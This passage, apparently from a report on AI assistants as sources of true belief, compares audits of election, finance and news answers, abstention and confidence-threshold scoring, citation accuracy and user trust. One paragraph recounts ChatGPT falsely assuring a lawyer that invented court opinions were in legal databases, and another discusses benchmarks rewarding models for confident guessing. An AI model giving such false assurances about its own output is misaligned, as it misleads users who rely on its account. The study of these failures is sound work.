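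States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports the lowest error rate of all. This American group tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In September and October 2025, it found factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses. But the second round covered three states instead of six, and partway through it Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. All 79 responses that States United collected through one of its test accounts were lists of this kind. Such a list makes no claims about voting, so the fall to zero is stronger evidence that ChatGPT improved than that Google did.

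The result for ChatGPT doesn't carry over to other questions either. Eight months later, Innovating for the Public Good found that ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated answers to a tenth of the voting questions it was asked. The later audit probably found more errors because it covered a much wider range of questions, not because ChatGPT had gotten worse. States United had asked a small set of basic questions in three states.

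### Questions about money and news

In September 2026, Saturn, a British firm that sells AI software to financial advisers, reported testing 18 models on 121 questions about matters such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax, asking each model every question five times. To pass, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the 17 models still in use failed 57 percent of the time. They failed 46 percent of the time on the easiest questions, about general financial literacy, and 88 percent of the time on those that combined several tax rules with precise figures. Saturn has some reason to prefer a severe test, because its customers compete with chatbots for the public's questions, but a severe test is also reasonable where a missed deadline costs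 money.

The best-known study of news answers is older. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers, a figure that beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* repeats. Gemini did worst, at 76 percent. This was the second round of the research, and it found some improvement since the first, a BBC study in February 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

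Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers, found the highest failure rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that 90 percent of their answers about elections failed.

### What counts as a failure

An answer failed Forum AI's test if it fell short on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Fewer than half of the failed answers about elections involved a factual error. Several other audits show a similar gap between the headline figure and the share of answers that contained a false claim.

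| Audit | Broad failure rate | What the broad rate includes | Answers with an error of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, elections (Bloomberg Government) | 90% | Errors, bias, poor choice of sources | Nearly 36% |
| Saturn, finance (Randall) | 57% | Errors and any missing figure, rule, warning or deadline | About 5% to 25% (estimate) |
| EBU and BBC, news (EBU) | 45% | Errors, poor sourcing and other significant problems | 20% (major accuracy problems only) |
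| ISD, voting in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 29% | Errors and incomplete or unclear answers | 12% (including outdated answers) |

The estimate for Saturn comes from its list of failure types. Invented rules and outdated guidance made up 8.4 percent of failures, or about 5 percent of all answers. Omissions and other incomplete answers made up 55.5 percent of failures. If all the other failures involved a false statement and the incomplete answers contained none, about 25 percent of all answers contained a false statement. In the EBU study, according to Library Learning Space, 31 percent of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems.

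People who quote these figures often lose the distinction. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, wrote that voters go to AI to check facts and that "the tools are getting it wrong nearly every time". That fits the 90 percent but not the 36 percent. Something similar happened after the *Washington Post* published a test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in October 2026. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports "a nearly 48-percent error rate" under its headline. According to the text below, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48 percent of the time and, when they did name one, were wrong 22 percent of the time. Out of 100 addresses, 48 would get no district, about 11 the wrong one and about 41 the right one. Goldman ranks ignorance above error, so a veritist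 would count the 48 and the 11 separately.

The narrower count isn't necessarily better, because an omission can do as much damage as an error. When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9 percent of its lists left out at least one declared candidate, although every answer was rated accurate. A reader could easily conclude that nobody else was running. ISD's figures may understate this problem. ISD reports in its summary that 12 percent of answers could meaningfully mislead a voter, but that includes only the outdated and inaccurate ones. Another 16 percent were incomplete, which ISD defines in its coding rules as missing information in a way that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

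### How the choice of questions changes the figure

Suppose that 90 percent of the questions people ask an assistant are about settled facts and everyday tasks, 8 percent are about recent or local rules, and 2 percent are about hoaxes that are going around. These numbers are invented, as are the error rates of the two assistants in the table.

| Kind of question | Share of what people ask | Errors by assistant A | Errors by assistant B |
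|---|---|---|---|
| Settled facts and everyday tasks | 90% | 2% | 4% |
| Recent or local rules | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| Hoaxes going around | 2% | 40% | 20% |
| **All questions, as people ask them** | **100%** | **3.8%** | **5.2%** |

The last row shows the average error rate, weighted by how often people ask each kind of question. For A, this is 0.9 × 2 + 0.08 × 15 + 0.02 × 40 = 3.8 percent. An auditor who asked A only about settled facts would report 2 percent, while one who asked only about hoaxes would report 40 percent. The choice of questions can also reverse a ranking, because B makes half as many errors as A on hoaxes but more errors overall.

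Innovating for the Public Good's audit shows the effect with real answers. Errors affected 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics, while 5.1 percent of answers across all its questions contained a clear factual error. Someone quoting the audit could cite either figure, and the first is nearly three times the second.

Google made this sort of objection to NPR's test, calling the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. Google is probably right that few people ask about a petition to remove Taiwan's president. But rare questions can account for a large share of the errors. In the example, questions about hoaxes make up 2 percent of the questions people ask A and about a fifth of its errors. An audit of propaganda is useful for estimating what happens to people who have seen the propaganda, but it doesn't measure the error rate across all questions.

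It would be natural to assume that questions designed to mislead always produce the worst scores, but ISD found otherwise. Besides its ordinary questions, it asked five leading ones for each state, on subjects such as voting by noncitizens and the security of drop boxes. All six models rejected the false claims at high rates, and none endorsed them more than 4 percent of the time. The same models gave outdated or inaccurate answers to 12 percent of the ordinary questions. (The 4 percent is itself uncertain, because ISD had an AI model grade these answers and estimated from a sample that it graded between 92 and 100 percent of them correctly.)

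A likely explanation is that fact-checkers and officials have written a lot about the old controversies, whereas a county's new deadline may appear on one official page and last year's deadline on many others. In ISD's audit, a fifth of DeepSeek's answers in English relied on information from past elections. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

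Full Fact's test supports the same conclusion. Its reporters asked each question just before their own fact check came out, when an assistant had the least information to draw on. Once the articles were online, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself. Publication didn't always fix the errors, though. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as real, and Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani but wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

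### One try or several

De la Fuente and colleagues warn that a model can give materially different answers to the same question on different occasions. So its score also depends on whether the auditors ask each question once or several times, and on whether they require every answer to be right.

Suppose a model has a 97 percent chance of answering any question correctly and its errors fall at random. It would answer the same question correctly five times in a row about 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵). If it instead always failed the same 3 percent of questions and always answered the rest correctly, the share it got right every time would stay at 97 percent however often anyone asked. If that share falls with repetition, then, some of the model's errors come and go.

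The single-try figure matters most to someone who asks once and acts on the answer. The stricter figure matters to someone who asks many related questions, or who needs to know whether a good answer is likely to be repeated. Asking again may expose errors that come and go, but simply repeating the question would not expose an error that the model makes every time. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that he recommends telling a chatbot to look at the evidence and the sources a second time, and that the second answer is usually better.

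Most audits can't distinguish between the two kinds. ISD asked each model each question once per language and calls its results a snapshot. Saturn's five runs would make the distinction possible, but its headline figure is an average.

### Which model people get

Saturn's results also differ by price. Free models failed 63 percent of the time and paid ones 49 percent. The best model overall was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a paid model that passed 61 percent of the time. The worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also from Anthropic and failed 82 percent of the time. A statement such as "Claude is unreliable on pensions" therefore means little unless it names the version. A model's ranking can also differ by date and subject. Gemini came last in the EBU's 2025 study of news and second among ISD's six models on voting in June 2026.

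Auditors often can't test exactly what the public uses. Full Fact tested its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to a model, and ISD did the same for five of its six. The consumer apps may add instructions or safeguards that an API lacks. Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date models in a way that "isn't representative of how most people use AI", and two of the three Gemini models tested were from an older generation. Full Fact replied that it can't tell which version people get in the apps.

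Google also said that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, the assistant consistently debunked them. But Google ran this check after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so it doesn't show how the website would have answered in the hours when the false claims were new. To settle the matter, somebody would have to test the apps and the API on the same day.

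### Chatbots and search engines

Most of these audits compare assistants' answers with a complete and correct one. ISD wrote out what a voter needed to know and marked the models against it, and Saturn did much the same for savers. This method measures how far assistants fall short of a perfect answer, but not whether people would do better without them, which depends on the source they would use instead.

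NPR's test is the exception. The researchers put the same 30 questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and looked at both the ordinary links on the first page and any AI summary above them. For this comparison they counted only complete failures to challenge the false story. Chatbots failed less often than the ordinary links, and AI summaries failed more often. People with such questions are therefore likely to be better off if they switch from a search engine to a chatbot, but worse off if they read only the AI summary.

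It is harder to say how much they gain or lose, because the scoring was lenient to both sides. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with nine misleading links and one good one would pass, although many readers would never click on the good one. A chatbot avoided complete failure if it got any part of the answer right. Meta AI, for example, wrote as if a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. The magazine had published no such report. Meta AI cautioned that confirmation was missing only in the sixth paragraph, which a hurried reader might not reach.

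Results for summaries also varied widely between search engines. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the false story most of the time. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk it, though that result rests on fewer than 15 answers. Even so, summaries deserve more attention than they get in these audits, because people read them without choosing to consult an AI.

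Nobody has made the equivalent comparison for voting or money. States United recommends each state's official election website, which is surely more accurate than a chatbot, but that is the wrong comparison for a voter who would never have visited the site. Saturn did not put its 121 questions to human advisers, who might also fail often if they answered from memory and a single missing warning counted as a failure. Until someone tests advisers, a saver can't use the 57 percent figure to decide whether to ask a chatbot or a person, and many savers would have asked neither.

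### Errors weighted by what people ask

The formula for an assistant's veritistic gain gives each question a weight for each user, but no audit described here has such weights. To calculate an error rate for ordinary use, auditors would need a random sample of the questions people ask, graded by someone who knows the answers. They could then weight the error rate for each kind of question by its share of the total, as in the invented example, and perhaps count questions about medicines or deadlines more heavily than idle ones. Mostly only the companies have records of these conversations, and releasing them would raise privacy problems.

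Innovating for the Public Good uses autocomplete suggestions, the nearest substitute for real chatbot questions because they come from real searches. But people may type short phrases into Google and describe their whole situation to a chatbot. As ISD points out, real users also add context, ask follow-up questions and have saved profiles that shape the replies, whereas its audit sent each question alone from a fresh start. A long conversation could correct an early mistake or build on it, and a test of single questions can't show which happens more often.

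Audits also change what they measure. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. These repairs help anyone who asks the same questions, but a better score on those questions would then be weak evidence of reliability on new ones. To track reliability over time, auditors have to write new questions for each round, choose them by the same method, and test them on the products people are using at the time.

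## Power and speed: how many questions are answered, and how quickly

An assistant that declined every question would never make an error but would have no power, because nobody would learn anything from it. If people believe every answer they get, power equals the share of questions the assistant answers, multiplied by the share of those answers that are right.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives an example from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 64.3 percent of the questions it attempted, but it declined 13 percent, so it was right on only 55.7 percent overall. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45 percent of the questions it had to answer from memory, so its power on those questions couldn't have exceeded 55 percent.

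### What abstention costs

Declining a question does not reduce an assistant's power if its answer would have been wrong. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had the same power, each describing 38.8 percent of the benchmark's subjects correctly. Gemma was wrong about 58.7 percent of the subjects and almost never declined, while Llama was wrong on about 30 percent and declined about 31 percent. As a result, 56 percent of the answers Llama gave were right, compared with 40 percent of Gemma's.

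An assistant that declines every question it has doubts about will usually withhold some right answers, because it can't tell exactly which of its doubtful answers are wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer without looking anything up. As a result, it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Other models abstain much more, such as GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half of the questions in the *KGHaluBench* test.

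### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. They start with the stage in which a model learns to imitate its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The proof shows that a model's error rate in writing statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate in the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but then it would no longer be imitating the text.

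Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that guesses when unsure outscores, on average, one that knows the same things but admits ignorance. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

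The point about scores is simple arithmetic. It is less certain that benchmarks are the main reason models guess, because companies that compete on the same benchmarks have built models that abstain at very different rates.

### Answering above a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. If the model has probability p of being right, then

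expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering above that threshold and abstaining otherwise. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) At 80 percent confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60 percent, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain.

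Suppose an assistant is asked 100 questions. It has a 96 percent chance of being right on each of 50 questions, a 70 percent chance on each of another 30, and a 20 percent chance on each of the remaining 20. The table shows the expected results of three policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty (t = 0) | Score, penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Score, penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
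| Answer everything | 73 | 27 | 0 | **73** | 46 | −8 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 69 | 11 | 20 | 69 | **58** | 36 |
| Answer if more than 75% sure | 48 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 46 | **42** |

Each scoring rule favours a different policy, even though the assistant's knowledge is the same. The second policy gives four fewer right answers than the first, but 16 fewer wrong ones. The third gives 21 fewer right answers than the second and only nine fewer wrong ones, which makes sense only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state t in the instructions. They think the penalty should ideally reflect the real harm of an error, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the user and the question.

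### Whether models follow the rule

So far, telling models the threshold has worked poorly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer up to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. The models they tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, still answered almost every question, even in a set of very hard expert questions.

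Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using the confidence each model reported. On the hard questions under high penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The models' stated confidence was useful enough to produce this large improvement, but it was still too high, and declining every question would have scored better, at 0.

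Wording can matter more than the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models at a threshold of 0.75 and found that they abstained on 20 percent of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. The models apparently responded to the option to abstain and ignored the number. A company could therefore make an assistant look far more careful by changing one sentence, without improving its judgment about which questions to decline.

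Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' work, four leading models abstained more as the confidence required to answer rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had declined every question. Models also seem to have their own thresholds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when given no threshold, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined questions as if it had to be about 77 percent sure to answer.

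### Current scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark that scores abstention separately from wrong answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, without searching the web. Their instructions state that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. This score ranks models in the same order as the all-or-nothing scale for true belief, suspended judgment and false belief. When the benchmark opened in November 2025, a model that declined every question would have placed fourth out of 36.

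Scores are now much higher. On the revised question set of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 percent right and a net score of 67. The model therefore got about 12 percent wrong and declined or gave partly correct answers to the other 9 percent.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4 percent. This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, and for Fable 5.2 it is a little over half. So Fable often guesses but gets many questions right, whereas the Gemini models nearly always decline to answer the questions they can't get right. This lowers their power. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so the Gemini models can't have gotten more than about 66 percent of the questions right, though they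 also got at most 4 percent of all the questions wrong.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give unreliable answers. In the 2025 results, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of only 26 percent, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5. Haiku declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, but it also got far fewer questions right. It got only 16 percent right and about 22 percent wrong, so about 42 percent of its clearly right or wrong answers were right. The figure for GPT-5 was about 44 percent.

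The hallucination rate of Google's models has fallen sharply. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. The questions have changed since then, but this can hardly explain a fall to 4 percent. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain, but not all of them have. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, finds that two of the three leading models it used for comparison guess at almost every factual question they can't answer.

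Artificial Analysis has also built abstention into its general ranking of models, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 percent. With these weights, a model can lower its overall score by answering one more question correctly. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90. Its hallucination rate is 120/210, or 57.1 percent, because the denominator counts only the questions it didn't get right. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 120/209, or 57.4 percent. That rise lowers the overall score by more than the extra right answer raises it. The same change would improve the model's net score.

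These benchmarks are a rough guide to power in everyday use. Their questions are harder than most of what people ask, and many assistants can search the web. The benchmarks also call for short answers. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that models abstain much less in long, open-ended answers than on short factual questions. In a long answer, the useful way to abstain would be to leave out or flag one doubtful detail, which a count of declined questions misses.

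### Truths that a rule shuts out

Fallis cites the philosopher William James's remark that a rule of thinking "would be an irrational rule" if it completely prevented him from recognising certain kinds of truth. The remark gives a reason not to sacrifice too much power for reliability, and for an assistant it counts most against blanket refusals. A rule against answering any question about elections or medicines blocks true answers however good the evidence is, whereas a threshold of 0.75 allows any true answer for which the assistant has good enough evidence.

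But James was discussing how a person should think, and a person has other sources. States United observed in early 2026 that Google answered many election questions with only a list of links. People can still learn the registration deadline this way, but it takes longer, and some will give up. *KGHaluBench* recommends what it calls constructive abstention, in which a model that declines to answer also explains where to find reliable information. This reduces the loss of power and leaves mostly a loss of speed.

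### Time to a true answer

"Speed" can mean how long a user takes to reach a true answer, how long a source takes to reflect a new event, or how long an error remains after someone notices it. Assistants reply within seconds or minutes, but the time to reach a true answer also includes any time spent checking the reply.

Suppose, in an invented example, that an assistant takes half a minute and is right 80 percent of the time, while a web search takes three minutes and is right 90 percent of the time. The assistant takes about 0.6 minutes per true answer and the search about 3.3. Now suppose the user spends two minutes checking each of the assistant's answers, catches every error and does a web search whenever she finds one. She spends an average of 0.5 + 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.1 minutes per question and gets a true answer 98 percent of the time, which works out to about 3.2 minutes per true answer.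 Checking takes up nearly all the time the assistant saved her, but she is right more often than if she had only searched.

There is little controlled evidence on this. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for a live event to attend. Those who had only a chat interface searched for longer, with some exchanging messages with the chatbot for a very long time. They also valued the event they chose less and were less satisfied. Choosing an event is a matter of taste, so we can learn little from the experiment about looking up facts. A direct reply is more useful to someone who needs a single date than to someone browsing, who can quickly scan a page of listings.

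*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how accurately people answered questions with a chatbot's help. Their accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. Visiting more web pages outside AI tools made almost no difference, so the time people spend checking may help less than the two minutes in the example did.

### Catching up with events

Without web search, an assistant has no information about events after its training text ends. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, so the model was about ten months out of date at release.

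Web search removes most of this lag, but an assistant still depends on somebody publishing a reliable page, and then has to choose that page over older ones. Full Fact's audit showed the first problem and ISD's the second. To measure the lag directly, researchers could ask an assistant the same question every hour after a rule changes and record when the answer changes. They would also need to vary the wording, since an assistant may use the new rule in one reply and the old one in the next.

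### How long errors last

Wikipedia's editors typically repaired vandalism within minutes, which Fallis attributes to the number of people who can make corrections. Wikipedia had about 75,000 active contributors when he wrote, and any reader who spotted a mistake could correct it immediately for everyone. Pages with few readers get fewer checks, but their errors also mislead fewer people. Corrections in print are much slower because, as Thagard points out, they have to wait for a further publication or a new edition.

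An assistant falls somewhere between the two. A user who notices an error can correct it in her own conversation, but this doesn't change what other people read, and the assistant may not accept the correction. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models place more confidence in an answer when it is their own than when it comes from a user. For some wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the user gave the answer and as high as 60 percent when the model did.

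How quickly an error disappears for everyone depends on where it came from. If the assistant took it from a web page, correcting that page may be enough. Publishing a new page can also help, as Full Fact's article on the fake Ryanair picture did. If the error is in the model itself, users have to wait for the company to retrain or replace the model, or to add a safeguard. Companies can act quickly when a journalist contacts them, as Microsoft and Google did after NPR's test, but ordinary users don't have that influence. A fix may also fail when the same question is worded differently, whereas a corrected Wikipedia entry is the same for every reader.

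Researchers could time Wikipedia's repairs because the site keeps a public history of every page. Assistants' replies are mostly private and leave no such history, so we have no comparable figure for how long their errors last. Vandalism is also often easier to spot than an honest mistake, so the time taken to repair it overstates how quickly Wikipedia corrects errors in general. Still, the way the two systems work suggests that Wikipedia is faster at correcting the errors its readers notice.

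### Cost to the user

Efficiency matters less in this comparison, because many assistants have free versions and ordinary web search is free too. The main cost is a subscription to a better model, which can be somewhat more reliable, as Saturn's test of financial questions showed. For most people, time and effort matter more than money. Fallis cites research showing that even serious scholars tend to choose sources that are easy to use over better ones that take more work. He adds that it can be rational to stop looking before finding the best available answer, since people want to save time and money as well as to know the truth.

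## From a true answer to a true belief: trust and checking

Someone who stops looking after one answer still has to decide whether to believe it. Veritists count beliefs, so a true answer adds nothing if the user ignores it, and a false one does little harm if she doubts it. An assistant's effect on its users therefore depends on how many right and wrong answers it gives and how often users believe each kind.

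In the table, four invented users each ask an assistant 100 questions.

| Share of answers that are right | Right answers the user believes | Wrong answers the user believes | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share of beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 45% | 72 | 9 | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 81 | 9 | 90% |

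The user in the second row is more sceptical than the user in the first, but she doubts every answer equally, so she ends up with fewer beliefs, and they are no more reliable. The user in the third row believes wrong answers half as often as right ones. Her beliefs are almost as reliable as those of the user in the last row, whose assistant makes half as many mistakes. General distrust only leaves a user with fewer true beliefs, unless she has some way of telling good answers from bad.

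Fallis calls a source verifiable if people can easily tell whether its information is accurate. Philosophers first argued about how this applies to a new kind of source in Wikipedia's early years.

### Tidy entries and hidden errors

P. D. Magnus argued in 2006 that Wikipedia's editing makes its errors harder to spot. Readers judge a doubtful claim partly by what surrounds it, so poor spelling or grammar, or an obviously false statement nearby, gives them a reason for caution. Contributors remove these signs when they tidy up one another's entries, but may leave subtler errors in place. A former editor of *Britannica* had compared the reader of Wikipedia to a visitor to a public restroom, who doesn't know who was there before him. Fallis uses this comparison to explain Magnus's worry, since nobody can tell how dirty the restroom is if earlier visitors have picked up the trash and wiped the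 counters. Magnus also pointed out that checking a claim on other websites can mislead, because many of them copy their content from Wikipedia.

Fallis replies that some of the lost cues were of little use. He cites research, some of it his own, in which spelling and grammatical mistakes were not correlated with inaccuracy. He accepts that deleting an implausible claim deprives some readers of a useful warning, but it also protects readers who would have believed the claim. He adds that people usually trust an encyclopedia entry because of the process that produced it rather than because they have looked into its author, and Wikipedia lets them inspect that process. Disputed entries carry warnings, and anyone can read an entry's past versions and the pages where contributors argued about it. A word-for-word copy on another site is also fairly easy to recognise.

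Who is right about removing implausible claims depends on whether errors cluster in the same entries. Suppose an entry contains one absurd statement and one plausible falsehood, and an editor deletes only the absurd one. If absurd statements tend to appear in bad entries, a reader who would have distrusted the whole entry now believes the falsehood. If they are scattered at random, the absurd statement was no evidence about the rest of the entry, so she loses no useful warning once the editor deletes it. Fallis has evidence on this for spelling errors but not for implausible claims. His argument from Wikipedia's open records is stronger, although he concedes that most readers look only at the current entry.

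### Five checks and how they fail

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) considers five ways people usually judge online claims and finds that most of them work badly on a chatbot's answers.

People often accept a claim because it comes from an authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be one, because it has a model of how people talk but no separate model of the world they talk about, and so produces sentences without regard to whether they are true. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the opinions were genuine, ChatGPT answered that legal databases contained them, although it could not search any.

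A veritist needn't accept this argument, since we rely on thermometers, which have no concern for the truth either. Marchal and colleagues note that, on a reliabilist view, a system doesn't have to understand truth as long as it reliably tracks it. Magnus believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. His more serious objection is that a chatbot has no stable track record. Error rates vary with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing the software. The audits of voting information support this objection, because the same models did much worse in Spanish than in English.

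Style is an even weaker guide to whether an answer is true. A person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so a person's fluency is some evidence of knowledge. But language models learn to write in an expert's style whether or not the content is right.

Checking whether a chatbot's answer is plausible can help a reader reject it but not accept it. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of philosophy papers. The chatbot told him that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The name alone shows that this is wrong, and Magnus thinks the error is reason enough to discount everything else the chatbot wrote about the thesis. A plausible answer deserves less trust when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person, because a person usually indicates when she is guessing.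 Wang and colleagues' experiments with penalties for wrong answers showed that the confidence recent models report is useful, though too high. Magnus's view that a chatbot's expressions of confidence are unrelated to the claims they accompany is therefore too strong for these models.

Absurd mistakes like the one about Popper are also cues that editors remove from Wikipedia and that better training presumably removes from chatbots. A model that no longer makes them is more reliable, but its users get less warning of its subtler errors, so those are harder to catch.

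Another check is to ask a source about something one already knows and, if it answers well, trust it on other questions. (Magnus calls this calibration, which is different from calibrated trust.) This works for human experts because their knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. With ChatGPT, starting with a familiar question made a false answer more likely. When Magnus asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis at the start of a conversation, the chatbot said it had no information. When he first asked about a well-known related argument, it often answered well, but then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible.

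The remaining check is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, helps little. In Full Fact's test, for example, a fake Ryanair picture fooled three different models. Magnus also wonders why a user who is going to consult traditional sources as well should ask the chatbot at all.

Magnus argues that chatbots frustrate the usual methods, but he doesn't claim to have proved that nobody should trust them. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is long outdated. His question about traditional sources now has a good answer, because an assistant that searches the web can find those sources and link to them, saving the user most of the work. Links are the closest thing assistants have to Wikipedia's open records, provided the links lead to the right page and people follow them.

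### Whether the links are right

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested this in February 2025 (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They then gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

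The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 percent of the queries. Perplexity did best, with 37 percent wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94 percent. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links. Users also got little warning that an answer might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 responses, so it gave at least 119 wrong answers without any sign of uncertainty. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more articles right than the free ones, but also more wrong, because they declined to answer less often.

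These figures don't mean that 60 percent of the links in ordinary answers were bad, because few people paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from, and the researchers ran each query only once. Companies have since replaced the models. The EBU's later figure of 31 percent for serious sourcing problems comes from a different task, so it doesn't show how much citations had improved. Neither test measured whether readers could confirm a claim on the linked page.

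Some bad links also do more harm than others. Anyone who clicks a link and gets an error page can see that something is wrong, but when a link opens a working page that doesn't support the claim, only people who read the page will notice. Citations may also affect people who don't click them. According to a BBC report that Columbia Journalism Review quotes, audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong.

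### Who trusts the answers and who clicks

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20 percent of people across all the countries surveyed trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37 percent who trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44 percent trust news from them, compared with 17 percent of those who don't use them. The survey can't show whether using chatbots increased people's trust or whether people who already trusted chatbots were more likely to try them.

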